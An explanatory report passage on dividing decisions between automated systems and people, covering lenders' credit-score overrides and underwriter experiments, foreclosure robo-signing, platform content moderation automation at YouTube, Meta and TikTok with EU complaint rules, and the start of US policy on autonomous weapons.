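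## How do lenders divide decisions between scores and underwriters?

In 1997, the supervisor of US national banks told them to track decisions in which an employee went against a credit score, including the reason and how the loan turned out. Health insurers have mostly kept comparable records to themselves. Lending also offers better evidence on human judgment than insurance does, because borrowers either repay or fall behind. Researchers have used it to compare software with underwriters, the employees who decide loan applications. In several studies the underwriters made worse decisions than the software, partly because they were under pressure to lend.

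### Cut-offs and the middle band

A credit score ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. In the simplest arrangement, the lender picks a cut-off, and software approves everyone above it and refuses everyone below it. Many lenders add a middle band and refer the applicants in it to an underwriter.

In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) describes how US car lenders divide these decisions, considering income, debts and the vehicle as well as credit scores. Software approves applicants with clean records and favorable terms, rejects those with very low scores or heavy debts, and refers many of the others to a credit analyst. It also refers applications with inconsistent data, such as a Social Security number that does not match the address. The analyst does not see everything that went into the software's recommendation and judges the application independently. An analyst may notice that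 an old bankruptcy is still lowering the score of someone whose finances have recovered, or that the stated income is implausible for the applicant's job.

US law requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused, but it generally does not require a person to make the decision. Software can therefore refuse a car loan without human involvement, although California law forbids it from refusing medical treatment this way.

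Lenders differ widely in how much they leave to human underwriters. In Khoei's data, Capital One and Ford Credit automated nearly all their car loans, Nissan's finance company underwrote more than half by hand, and Fifth Third Bank used only human underwriters. These shares barely changed between 2018 and 2022. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan report that lenders underwrote around two thirds of US mortgages in 2023 with the automated systems of Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the two big government-backed mortgage buyers.

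### High-side and low-side overrides

An underwriter can override a score by refusing an applicant who scored above the cut-off (a *high-side override*) or approving one who scored below it (a *low-side override*). The standard definitions come from *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

Suppose 1,000 people apply and the cut-off score is 200. If 600 score above it and the bank refuses 30 of them, the high-side override rate is 5 percent. If the bank approves 20 of the 400 who score below it, the low-side rate is also 5 percent. Each rate counts every applicant on its side of the cut-off, including those nobody reviewed, so it is usually lower than an override rate based only on reviewed cases.

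Some banks referred everyone who scored in a middle band, between 190 and 210, to an analyst and left all of them out of their override figures. The OCC called this inappropriate and told banks to measure overrides from the top of the band, so that an approval at 200 counts as a low-side override. If analysts approve 60 of 100 applicants in the band, the banks' method records no overrides and the OCC's method records 60. The difference matters because people make most of their decisions in this band.

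The OCC also sorted overrides by reason. Some follow a bank policy for certain kinds of application. Others are based on information the model lacks, such as large deposits at the same bank. The rest come from what the OCC called "gut feeling". A bank that records the reason for each override can check each group of loans separately, including whether its underwriters' hunches were right.

This check works much better for low-side overrides, because the bank can see within about two years whether the borrower repaid. A high-side override turns the applicant down, so the bank has no loan to follow. A bank that tracks overrides can therefore spot an underwriter who is too generous more easily than one who is too harsh.

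### What supervisors expected, and what changed in 2026

In its 1997 bulletin, the OCC told banks to set a maximum override rate, report overrides by reason and phase out any kind they could not show to be effective. It was concerned that too many overrides would defeat the purpose of having a score. The OCC relied on records to protect banks from their own staff, which is almost the reverse of the approach behind California's medical rules, where the legislature relied on a doctor to protect patients from software.

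Overrides also raised a concern about discrimination, because staff can make exceptions more readily for some groups than for others. OCC examiners therefore compared applicants approved through overrides with refused applicants from legally protected groups who had scored about as well. If the score alone decides, the bank can point to a difference in scores to explain why it treated two applicants differently. A score can also discriminate, and the bulletin covered that separately.

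The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank supervisor, similarly says in its examination manual that examiners should expect a bank's management to review reports on how overrides perform (FDIC, 2024).

On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve replaced their guidance on *model risk*, the risk of loss from relying on a faulty or misused model. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdraws the 1997 bulletin and its appendix, which defined overrides. The replacement text, in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, covers how banks should build, test and monitor models but does not mention overrides.

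The new guidance is also looser. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. They can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices, and the ban on discrimination in lending still applies. The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, but the agencies plan to ask for comments on how banks use them.

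The change does not move any decisions from people to machines. Banks may well keep tracking overrides, since the figures help them make money. But supervisors no longer have a current common definition for comparing banks, and a bank that stops tracking overrides would be slower to notice if its underwriters began to follow the score in every case, or to ignore it.

### Software against underwriters

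Human and automated lending are usually hard to compare because lenders send different applicants to each. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) avoided this problem by analyzing 140,000 car loan applications from an experiment that randomly assigned each one to a human underwriter or to software. The underwriters worked with written guidelines on how to weigh factors such as credit score and income when pricing a loan.

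Loans underwritten by software earned 10.2 percent more profit than those underwritten by people and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate. The difference in default rates is relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 loans from human underwriters had defaulted, about 93 of every 1,000 from the software would have. People and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the human underwriters' results fell sharply, while the software's stayed fairly stable.

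In this experiment, people did worst on the hard cases, which calls into question the usual practice of automating easy cases and referring hard ones to people. Jansen and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that people have a limited capacity to analyze many factors at once. The second is a conflict of interest, since the gap was wider where underwriters had most to gain from bending the rules. Car dealers send an application to several lenders, so an underwriter who wants to win the business has a reason to set the price too low.

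The experiment tested replacing underwriters, so it does not show how well they would have reviewed the software's recommendations. It also measured success from the lender's side, and part of the extra profit came from charging borrowers higher interest rates.

### When an underwriter adds something

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested the effect of letting people adjust a machine's recommendation. They worked with Credit2B, which recommends credit limits to suppliers that let business customers pay later. Many of these suppliers needed Credit2B's report to approve a sale on credit, which limited how far they could depart from its figure. In November 2018, the researchers gave a random half of 428 suppliers an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended limit, and instructed them to use it to add their "expertise and private information".

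Suppliers with the slider departed further from the recommendations, mostly by making many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases. Over the next two months, late payments fell 13 percent more among their customers than in the control group. All of the improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little data. Discretion made no measurable difference for listed companies or for private ones with accounts.

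The slider made results worse when several suppliers were competing for the same customers. Suppliers with the slider took on more credit risk with these customers, but their total orders also grew much more than the control group's, so some may have accepted the risk on purpose. The experiment was short, the researchers did not register their planned comparisons in advance, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

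The two experiments suggest that lenders would do better to refer applicants about whom an underwriter can learn something new than those whose applications look complicated. People did badly in the car loan experiment, where applications were hard because they contained many interacting numbers, but did well in this one, where something important was missing from the application.

The information an underwriter sees also matters. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) had people evaluate loan applications alongside an algorithm, varying whether they received limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone.

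In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that the experiment changed what the evaluators could see, although the article describes it as encouraging loan officers to question the AI. Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons barely increased how often they disagreed with it, but their overrides became more accurate. They did best when they spotted a contradiction, such as a recommendation that did not fit the factors the algorithm had highlighted. Frequent disagreement made decisions worse. The accurate overrides mainly approved applicants whom the algorithm would have wrongly refused, and risky approvals did not rise significantly.

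Explanations helped loan evaluators more than they helped the radiologists who followed wrong advice even when they could read the AI's reasoning. This may be because a loan evaluator can check a short list of factors against the file. Lu's *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* summarizes a related experiment in which people who had both extensive information and the machine's explanations reduced defaults compared with the machine alone.

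### A lender that brought its loan officers back

One Chinese lender has tried all three arrangements. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that loan officers decided the company's small business loans from 2016 to 2020, and software decided all of them from 2021 to mid-2023. Then regulators capped the company's interest rates at 24 percent, so the software could no longer offset high risks with high rates. The company also wanted to reach customers whose accounts revealed less about them. It hired experienced loan officers and gave them the final decision.

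The software now analyzes more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company assigns each application at random to an officer, who spends about 30 minutes in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who handled it. The officer must write down the reasons for the decision.

Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The software had recommended refusing about 61 percent of them. The officers' loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan (roughly $1,800), compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan if the company had followed the software. The average gain was only 0.2 percent of the amount lent. The officers reduced the profit on about 43 percent of the loans.

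The profit that officers added varied with the circumstances. In the table, −1.0 means that the officer added one percentage point less profit, as a share of the amount lent, than on other loans.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's notes mention family support for the borrower | 12.7% | +0.5 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +0.4 |
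| Officer approved the loan in the busiest hours | 25.6% | −0.2 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | 41.1% | −0.7 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same hometown | 5.0% | −1.0 |
| Borrower also had loans from other institutions | 38.3% | −1.5 |

The officers helped when they learned information the software lacked. They did harm when they had a reason to be lenient, and when a borrower had several loans, a kind of complicated case that software handles well. Chen and colleagues attribute the harm in cases with several loans to officers' distrust of the algorithm, but they only inferred this distrust from the type of loan.

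The profit figures also depend on assumptions. Nobody knows how each loan would have turned out on the software's terms, so Chen and colleagues assumed that the same borrowers would have defaulted. For loans the software would have refused, they assumed the company would have lent the money to someone else. The officers lent more on average, and a larger loan earns more if the borrower repays. This lender usually recovers at least the principal, sometimes by contacting the borrower's relatives and business associates. The small average gain is therefore less certain than the finding that an officer's value varies widely from loan to loan.

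### Pay and pressure

The Chinese lender showed approvals in real time on a large screen in a meeting room, so officers could see who was falling behind. Officers who were behind made less profitable decisions. In July 2024, the company began basing half of each officer's evaluation on the default rate of past loans. After that, family support and business prospects in an officer's notes were associated with larger gains, and hometown ties did less harm. But the effects of peer pressure, fatigue and distrust of the software worsened.

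Paying loan officers for volume can remove the judgment they are there to provide. The economists Sumit Agarwal and Itzhak Ben-David studied a bank that rewarded some of its loan officers for the volume of loans they made. As Costello and colleagues summarize the 2018 study, these officers paid less attention to *soft information*, which is hard to put into numbers, and relied more on the data a model would use. Their loans later performed worse. Officers in that position still make the decisions, but they add little information to the score and have an incentive to approve.

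Given these results, a lender whose underwriters make worse decisions than a model while being rewarded for closing deals could automate the decisions or change the reward. The car loan experiment is good evidence for automating decisions under the incentives its underwriters had, but weaker evidence about underwriters whose pay depends on whether borrowers repay.

### What happens in a crisis

A model learns from past borrowers, so it can fail when conditions change suddenly. Khoei used the COVID-19 pandemic to test this with a sample of 179,968 loans. At Nissan's finance company, software became much more likely to decide a loan once the applicant's credit score reached 720, and Volkswagen's finance company had similar jumps at 660 and 700. Borrowers just above and just below these scores were very similar, so Khoei could compare them to estimate the effect of automation.

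Before the pandemic, default rates did not clearly differ between automated loans and those reviewed by people. After it began, automated loans were an estimated 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year and 14.3 points more likely within three years. These figures are hard to take literally, because only 2.7 percent of all the loans in the sample defaulted within three years. The method also magnifies any error, because it extrapolates from a cut-off that changed the chance of automation by only about 8 percentage points. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, and a broader comparison supports it. One-year defaults rose by 1.2 percentage points more at lenders that had automated everything than at lenders that also used people.

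During the pandemic, human underwriters made smaller and shorter loans than the software did. Khoei argues that the underwriters realized government relief had inflated credit scores and that layoffs were coming in some industries. That is plausible, but loan records do not show what underwriters were thinking. The gap later narrowed, probably because lenders updated their models with newer data.

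Lenders with underwriters shifted only 2.6 percent of their loans from software to people. Their existing underwriters had little spare time, and new ones take a long time to train. Fully automated lenders had no underwriters to shift loans to. A lender that hands loan decisions to software because of good results in a stable economy may be unable to return them to people when it most needs to, just as a screening program cannot restore double reading without enough radiologists.

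### When the score is the decision

Under Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, a lender may let software alone refuse a loan only if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, EU or national law authorizes it, or the applicant has explicitly consented. When the lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice rejected an argument that credit bureaus had been able to make for years, that none of this concerned them because they only supplied a score and the lender decided. The case began when a lender refused a German applicant, who then asked SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit bureau, how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and the general method but treated the details as a trade secret.

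The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender's step counted, applicants would have no right to an explanation from the bureau, which knew how the score worked, and could only ask the bank, which did not know.

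The ruling makes it harder to satisfy Article 22 with a nominal review. Even when a bank employee formally approves every refusal, the bureau's calculation can count as the decision if the employee nearly always follows the score. The court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A lender's override records would be useful evidence of its reliance on the score, but the override rate alone cannot show how carefully employees reviewed the applications.

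The UK's 2025 reform, by contrast, loosened the rules on automated decisions. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Lenders no longer have to meet one of Article 22's three conditions to make most such decisions, but they must offer similar safeguards. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The SCHUFA ruling came after Brexit and does not bind UK courts.

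A pending European Commission proposal from November 2025 would reword Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It also specifies that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. That would settle an old objection to automated lending, that software cannot be necessary for a task bank clerks used to do. In the EU, as in the UK, a person would then mostly get involved after a refusal, when the applicant asks.

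### Robo-signing

The best-known case of nominal review in American lending involved foreclosures, not credit scores. In many US states, a lender must go to court to foreclose on a home. It can often win without a trial by filing an affidavit in which an employee swears to personal knowledge of the debt and the borrower's default. The process relies on that employee to check the records before the borrower loses the home.

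During the housing crisis, companies that collected mortgage payments had employees sign foreclosure affidavits in bulk. Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, testified to signing about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one a minute if he did nothing else in an eight-hour day. He had not personally verified much of what was in the affidavits, and he did not sign them in front of a notary, although the documents stated that he had. Employees at other large banks described similar routines, and the press called them "robo-signers".

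The practice came to light through individual lawsuits. In June 2010, Thomas Cox, a retired bank lawyer volunteering for a homeowner in Maine, questioned Stephan under oath about how the affidavits were made. GMAC halted evictions in 23 states that September, and JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America soon suspended foreclosures too. Courts had accepted such affidavits for years because they couldn't tell from a signed and notarized page whether anyone had read the file.

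In February 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. It covered other abuses too, and most of the money went to relief for borrowers, such as reducing what they owed. The settlement required servicers to base affidavits on a review of the records and barred them from paying staff by volume in ways that encouraged haste.

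When federal supervisors examined 2,800 foreclosure files, they found that most of the borrowers were seriously behind on their loans. But they also found foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, because the borrower was protected as a member of the armed forces, had just filed for bankruptcy, or was keeping up payments under a trial plan to modify the loan. A person who read the file before signing might have noticed these problems.

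## What do online platforms still leave to human moderators?

A mortgage company could have hired enough people to read its foreclosure files, but no large platform could hire enough to read everything its users post. Moderators therefore see only the small share that software sends them or that users dispute.

### From upload to appeal

A post can pass through four stages:

1. Software scans the post and estimates the chance that it breaks a rule. Users can also report it.
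2. If the estimate is above a high threshold, the software removes the post by itself. If it is below a low one, the post stays up. The software refers anything in between to a person.
3. Referred posts wait in a queue, which software typically sorts by how much harm each could do and how fast it is spreading. A moderator then decides each one.
4. If the platform removes the post, its author can appeal, and a person or another piece of software looks at it again.

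Many videos that score between the thresholds are false alarms. In normal times, moderators clear millions of flagged videos each quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), and their decisions help train the software. Lowering the upper threshold shortens the moderators' queue and removes harmful videos sooner, but it also removes more harmless ones.

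Moderators sometimes disagree about whether a post breaks the rules. In May 2023, a news outlet in Pakistan shared a video of a politician telling parliament that public officials, including himself, should be hanged. Meta's software flagged it 45 times as possible incitement. One reviewer found a violation, another found none, and Meta's specialists then decided that the video broke no rule. Any error rate for moderation therefore depends on whose judgment is treated as correct.

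### Spring 2020

In March 2020, platforms sent their moderators home to protect their health during the pandemic, and many could not work from there at first. The platforms did not do this because software was ready to replace the moderators, so the following months are a rough natural experiment in moderation with fewer people.

YouTube let software remove more videos by itself rather than limit removals to what its remaining moderators had time to check. It knew that some harmless videos would be removed too. In violent extremism and child safety, it accepted lower accuracy to catch as much as possible, and removals more than tripled. The removal figures below come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and the appeal figures from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

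| YouTube | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The doubled success rate of appeals is good evidence that YouTube made more mistakes with fewer moderators. It doesn't show that half of all removals were wrong, because creators with a good case are more likely to appeal. Creators appealed only about 3 percent of removals in each quarter. In the second quarter, YouTube reinstated 1.4 percent of the videos it removed, a figure closer to a minimum error rate than an estimate.

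YouTube kept people involved in a different decision, whether to penalize a creator whose video was removed. A removal normally brings a *strike*, a penalty that can eventually lead to the loss of the creator's channel. During this period, YouTube did not issue strikes for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident of a violation. The number of channels it removed stayed at about 2 million a quarter while video removals doubled. Some creators may not have appealed because they had less to lose, which could explain why the share of removals they appealed did not rise along with the mistakes.

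Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, reports that the number of pieces of hate speech acted on at Facebook rose from 9.6 million in the first quarter of 2020 to 22.5 million in the second, and credits better detection software. Action on terrorist content also rose, from 6.3 million pieces to 8.7 million.

When its moderators went home, Facebook often acted on less content in the areas where it relied more on people. Action on suicide and self-injury content on Facebook fell from 1.7 million pieces to 911,000, according to Gizmodo (2020). The moderators' absence cannot explain the whole decline from 5 million pieces in the last quarter of 2019, because most of it came before they went home. On Instagram, action on this content rebounded from 277,400 pieces in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.3 million in the third, according to Facebook's *Community Standards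 Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020). Action on child nudity and sexual exploitation there rose from 481,000 pieces to 1.0 million. On Facebook, however, action on child exploitation content had increased during the spring.

Moderators matter in these categories partly because software uses their decisions to find identical or nearly identical copies of a post, so one missing decision can leave many harmful posts online. But these figures count only the content the company acted on, and Facebook was changing its software during the same months.

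YouTube assigned extra resources to appeals that spring, while Facebook could not always offer them. Facebook users could still register disagreement, and staff reviewed many of those cases, but the company lost much of the kind of information that had revealed YouTube's mistakes.

YouTube later put people back on checking potentially harmful videos, Search Engine Journal reports. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, said computers lacked people's understanding of cultural context and nuance, according to YouGov. YouTube could reverse the change quickly because its moderators still had jobs to return to. The episode does not count as a release, because YouTube had no evidence that software could safely decide alone and expected more mistakes.

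### Meta's product reviews

Platforms also have people review features before launch. A change to how people share posts can affect more users than any single removal, so Meta had staff assess new features and updates for risks to privacy, children and public debate. These assessors had to approve each change before it could reach billions of users.

In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported that, according to internal documents, software would handle up to 90 percent of the company's risk assessments. A product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met those requirements. People review a project by hand if it involves new risks or the team wants more feedback, but the team decides whether to request that review.

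Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", keeping human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and auditing the software's decisions. But according to the documents NPR described, Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Both accounts can be true if the software reliably identifies the low-risk projects in those areas, but neither the documents nor Meta's reply includes an error rate for that sorting.

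Meta's new process lets product teams decide whether to refer a feature for manual review, and they have a reason not to. Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch, and a manual review takes time. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, thought automation could reduce duplicated work if people still provided checks. An audit is one such check, but it may find a problem only after the feature is in use.

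The plan treated the European Union differently, leaving decisions and oversight for products and user data there with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland. NPR notes that the EU's Digital Services Act places stricter duties on platforms. A feature could therefore get more human scrutiny in one market than in another, even if it posed the same risks to users.

### What Meta kept for people in 2026

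In March 2026, Meta announced a gradual move to "AI-first enforcement", in which newer AI systems take over much of the work of applying its content rules. People would still write the rules, evaluate the software and make "the most complex, high-impact decisions". Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) gives two examples of such decisions: ruling on a final appeal against a disabled account and informing the police when the law requires it.

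In its news announcement, Meta (2026) used weaker wording, promising only that people would "continue to play a key role" in such decisions. A person who makes the final decision determines whether the account stays disabled or is restored. A "key role" could mean something less, such as checking a sample of the software's decisions.

| Policy | What people decide | What software can decide |
|---|---|---|
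| YouTube, spring 2020 | Most strikes against creators | Removal of a video |
| Meta's product reviews, 2025 | "Novel and complex" issues, and reviews a product team requests | Launches that count as low-risk |
| Meta's content enforcement, 2026 | Final appeals over disabled accounts, legally required reports to police, other "high-impact" decisions | Most other enforcement, once the software passes Meta's tests |
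| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Complaints, at least in part | The original removal or suspension |

Meta's 2025 list reserves cases for people based on difficulty, while its 2026 examples are based on how serious the consequences are. The 2026 examples are easier to check. Anyone can tell whether a case is an appeal over a disabled account, but people can disagree about whether it is "novel and complex." But the 2026 examples are narrow, and neither covers the initial decision to disable an account or an appeal over a single deleted post. Meta could count such cases among its other "high-impact" decisions, though it has not published a rule placing them there.

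### Meta's accuracy figures

Meta said it would deploy each system only after the system had consistently outperformed current methods. The company compares the software's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. In early tests, the software caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. It also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught, and cut user reports of accounts impersonating the most targeted celebrities by over 80 percent.

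Later figures showed a much smaller improvement than the headline result for sexual solicitation. In Meta's internal tests, language models made 13 percent fewer errors than human reviewers on average and found 10 percent more violations, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. If reviewers got 100 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, the models would get 87 wrong.

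Testing new software against current methods provides the right kind of evidence for a release, but Meta's published results are hard to evaluate because they omit both the number of cases and the underlying error rates. An average can also hide languages or types of content where the software does worse than people. Meta says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, far more than the roughly 80 languages it covered before, but that does not show how accurate they are in each language. Meta has also told staff to replace Google's Gemini with its own Muse Spark model for moderation, and would have to repeat the tests for the new model, as a screening program needs to recheck its readings after a software update.

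In March, Meta said the change would happen "over the next few years", but by June language models had taken over about half of the requests that would have gone to human reviewers. Meta was aiming for 90 percent or more in some categories by the end of the year. Some employees told the *Financial Times* that this was too fast and that Meta lacked adequate ways to measure performance. Meta rejected the criticism. iFeng's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), summarizing the same report, says the change could save billions of dollars a year. Accuracy may improve too, but the savings give Meta a reason to continue even where it falls.

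### Errors and staffing since then

Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's software was deleting accounts by mistake and that users who appealed often reached only more AI. This does not necessarily break Meta's promise, which covers the *final* decision on an appeal, but the promise does little to help users who cannot get past the automated stage.

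Several mistakes affected politics in the fall. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes on October 17, at the height of a national day of action. Administrators could not get into the account for several hours. Meta first blamed unusually high activity, then said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles.

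In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting the campaign's reach before the October election. Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally, but prosecutors argued that the errors had varied by candidate. After a court ordered equal treatment, Meta listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. Restrictions would still take effect before anyone reviewed them, and the measure covered very few users.

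These cases show that automated restrictions can do harm before a person intervenes. They do not prove that the new language models make more mistakes than moderators did, because Meta attributed the No Kings suspension to a security system and the problems in Brazil to technical errors. Human moderators also make serious mistakes, and nobody has published a count of comparable cases before and after the change.

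Staff accounts give some reason for concern about Meta's ability to correct errors. One employee told *The Guardian* in November that moderation now ran with "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). Others said that the software struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes fixed (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta responded with the 13 percent figure and said that users can appeal. The employees are anonymous and saw only parts of the operation, but Meta's average does not address their complaint about difficult cases.

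Job cuts also make the shift to AI moderation harder to reverse. Meta planned to use fewer moderators from outside firms such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Elsewhere in the company, Meta considered cutting some teams by up to 60 percent but canceled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents underdelivered (Stan, *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, 2026).

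### Moderator cuts at TikTok

TikTok began replacing moderators earlier. In October 2024, it told UK staff that proposed job cuts would let it use technology for "greater accuracy, consistency, and scalability", according to an email obtained by The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024). The company said automated systems were removing 80 percent of the content that broke its rules. Influencer Marketing Hub's *TikTok AI Shift Puts UK Content Moderation Staff at Risk* reports that the company was citing 85 percent by 2025.

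Eurofound (2025) records that TikTok announced plans in July 2025 to cut about 165 jobs in Berlin, 150 of them in trust and safety. Moderators went on strike. The Guardian's *TikTok to replace trust and safety team in Germany with AI* (2025) reports that the company meant to replace the team with AI and contract workers. Some decisions would therefore pass to other people. In August, TikTok put hundreds of UK moderation jobs at risk. OECD's *TikTok Lays Off Moderators, Increases Reliance on AI for Content Moderation* (2025) recorded concerns about user safety but no reported harm at the time.

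TikTok's percentages measure the share of removals made by software, not how well the software works. They exclude violating posts that stayed up and do not show how many removals were wrong. A platform could raise its automated share by lowering the threshold for removal, but its accuracy would then get worse.

### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives EU users a free way to dispute a platform's decision about a post or account. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. According to Prighter's copy of the text, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint shows that the post broke neither the law nor the platform's terms. It must also explain its answer.

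Article 20(6) is much broader than Meta's two examples, since it covers complaints about a single deleted comment as well as a closed account. It bars platforms from deciding complaints by software alone but does not specify what the supervising staff must read or how long a review should take. A platform might have software draft the answers and staff approve them in batches, then argue that a person was involved, much as Cigna did with its doctors' signatures.

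The number of complaints makes quick reviews tempting. TikTok reported about 15.4 million complaints for the second half of 2025. Reviewing them all in six months would take roughly 570 full-time reviewers at two minutes per complaint, but fewer than 50 at ten seconds.

The Act also requires platforms, except small ones, to publish reports on their moderation that describe their use of automation and give indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms must report twice a year and break down the accuracy indicators and their moderation staff by EU language. This could reveal weak moderation in a particular language that an overall average would hide. The Act does not prescribe one method for measuring accuracy, so one platform may report a lower error rate than another only because its test was easier.

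Complaint outcomes are another sign of errors. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* collects them from the very large platforms' reports for July to December 2025. Platforms that disclosed outcomes reversed 39.1 percent of 45.3 million decisions in full or in part.

| Service | Complaints | Decisions reversed, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not disclosed |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
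| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| SHEIN | 515,000 | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 427,000 | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 131,000 | 11.8% |

These percentages cover only disputed decisions and do not separate those originally made by software from those made by people, so they are not error rates for automated moderation. Services also define complaints differently.

A reversal rate is as ambiguous as an override rate. YouTube's 9.6 percent could mean that the original decisions were sound, that the complaints were groundless, or that reviewers were reluctant to overturn decisions. Users who lose can go to an independent out-of-court body. Most of the few thousand rulings went against the platforms, but those cases may have been unusually strong. To estimate the error rate directly, a platform would need people to recheck a random sample of all its decisions, including undisputed ones, without seeing the original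 outcome.

Platforms can also stop considering complaints from users who repeatedly file plainly unfounded ones. YouTube accounted for about 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions for this reason in the same six months. The suspensions leave moderators more time for better cases if YouTube reviews complaints carefully, but if it doesn't, some users with valid complaints have lost access to a human reviewer because earlier reviewers were wrong.

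## Which uses of force need a human decision, and what happened as the pace rose?

Unlike an account deletion, a military strike cannot be reversed on appeal, so armed forces have to apply human judgment before the weapon hits. The faster they fight, the less time they have for it. The main US rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. It does not require a person to approve each attack, though many news reports suggest that it does.

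### What "appropriate" judgment means

The directive requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls the word "a flexible term", whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. According to the primer, human judgment can consist of broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and need not include manual control.

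Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to patrol a stretch of sea for two hours and attack any enemy warship of a certain class. The commander has decided where, when and why to use force, and the drone selects the ship. The directive permits this if the weapon passes the required tests and reviews. The drone must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request input from an operator. Whoever authorizes the mission must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the military's own orders on when to fire.

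The directive classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target.

| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | Operator's part after activation |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | None needed if the operator has already chosen the target |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | None needed |

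An operator can also choose a "specific target group", such as one formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank does not count as a group. A missile that an operator sends after six tanks visible on a screen is semi-autonomous, while a missile that searches for any tank of a given model is autonomous.

In June 2026, a Pentagon official gave a different account to the news outlet NOTUS for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The official cited the directive for the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may describe how US forces have operated so far, but it does not match the directive, which defines autonomous weapons by their ability to attack without further human input and sets out how to get them approved.

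### Senior review and its exceptions

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

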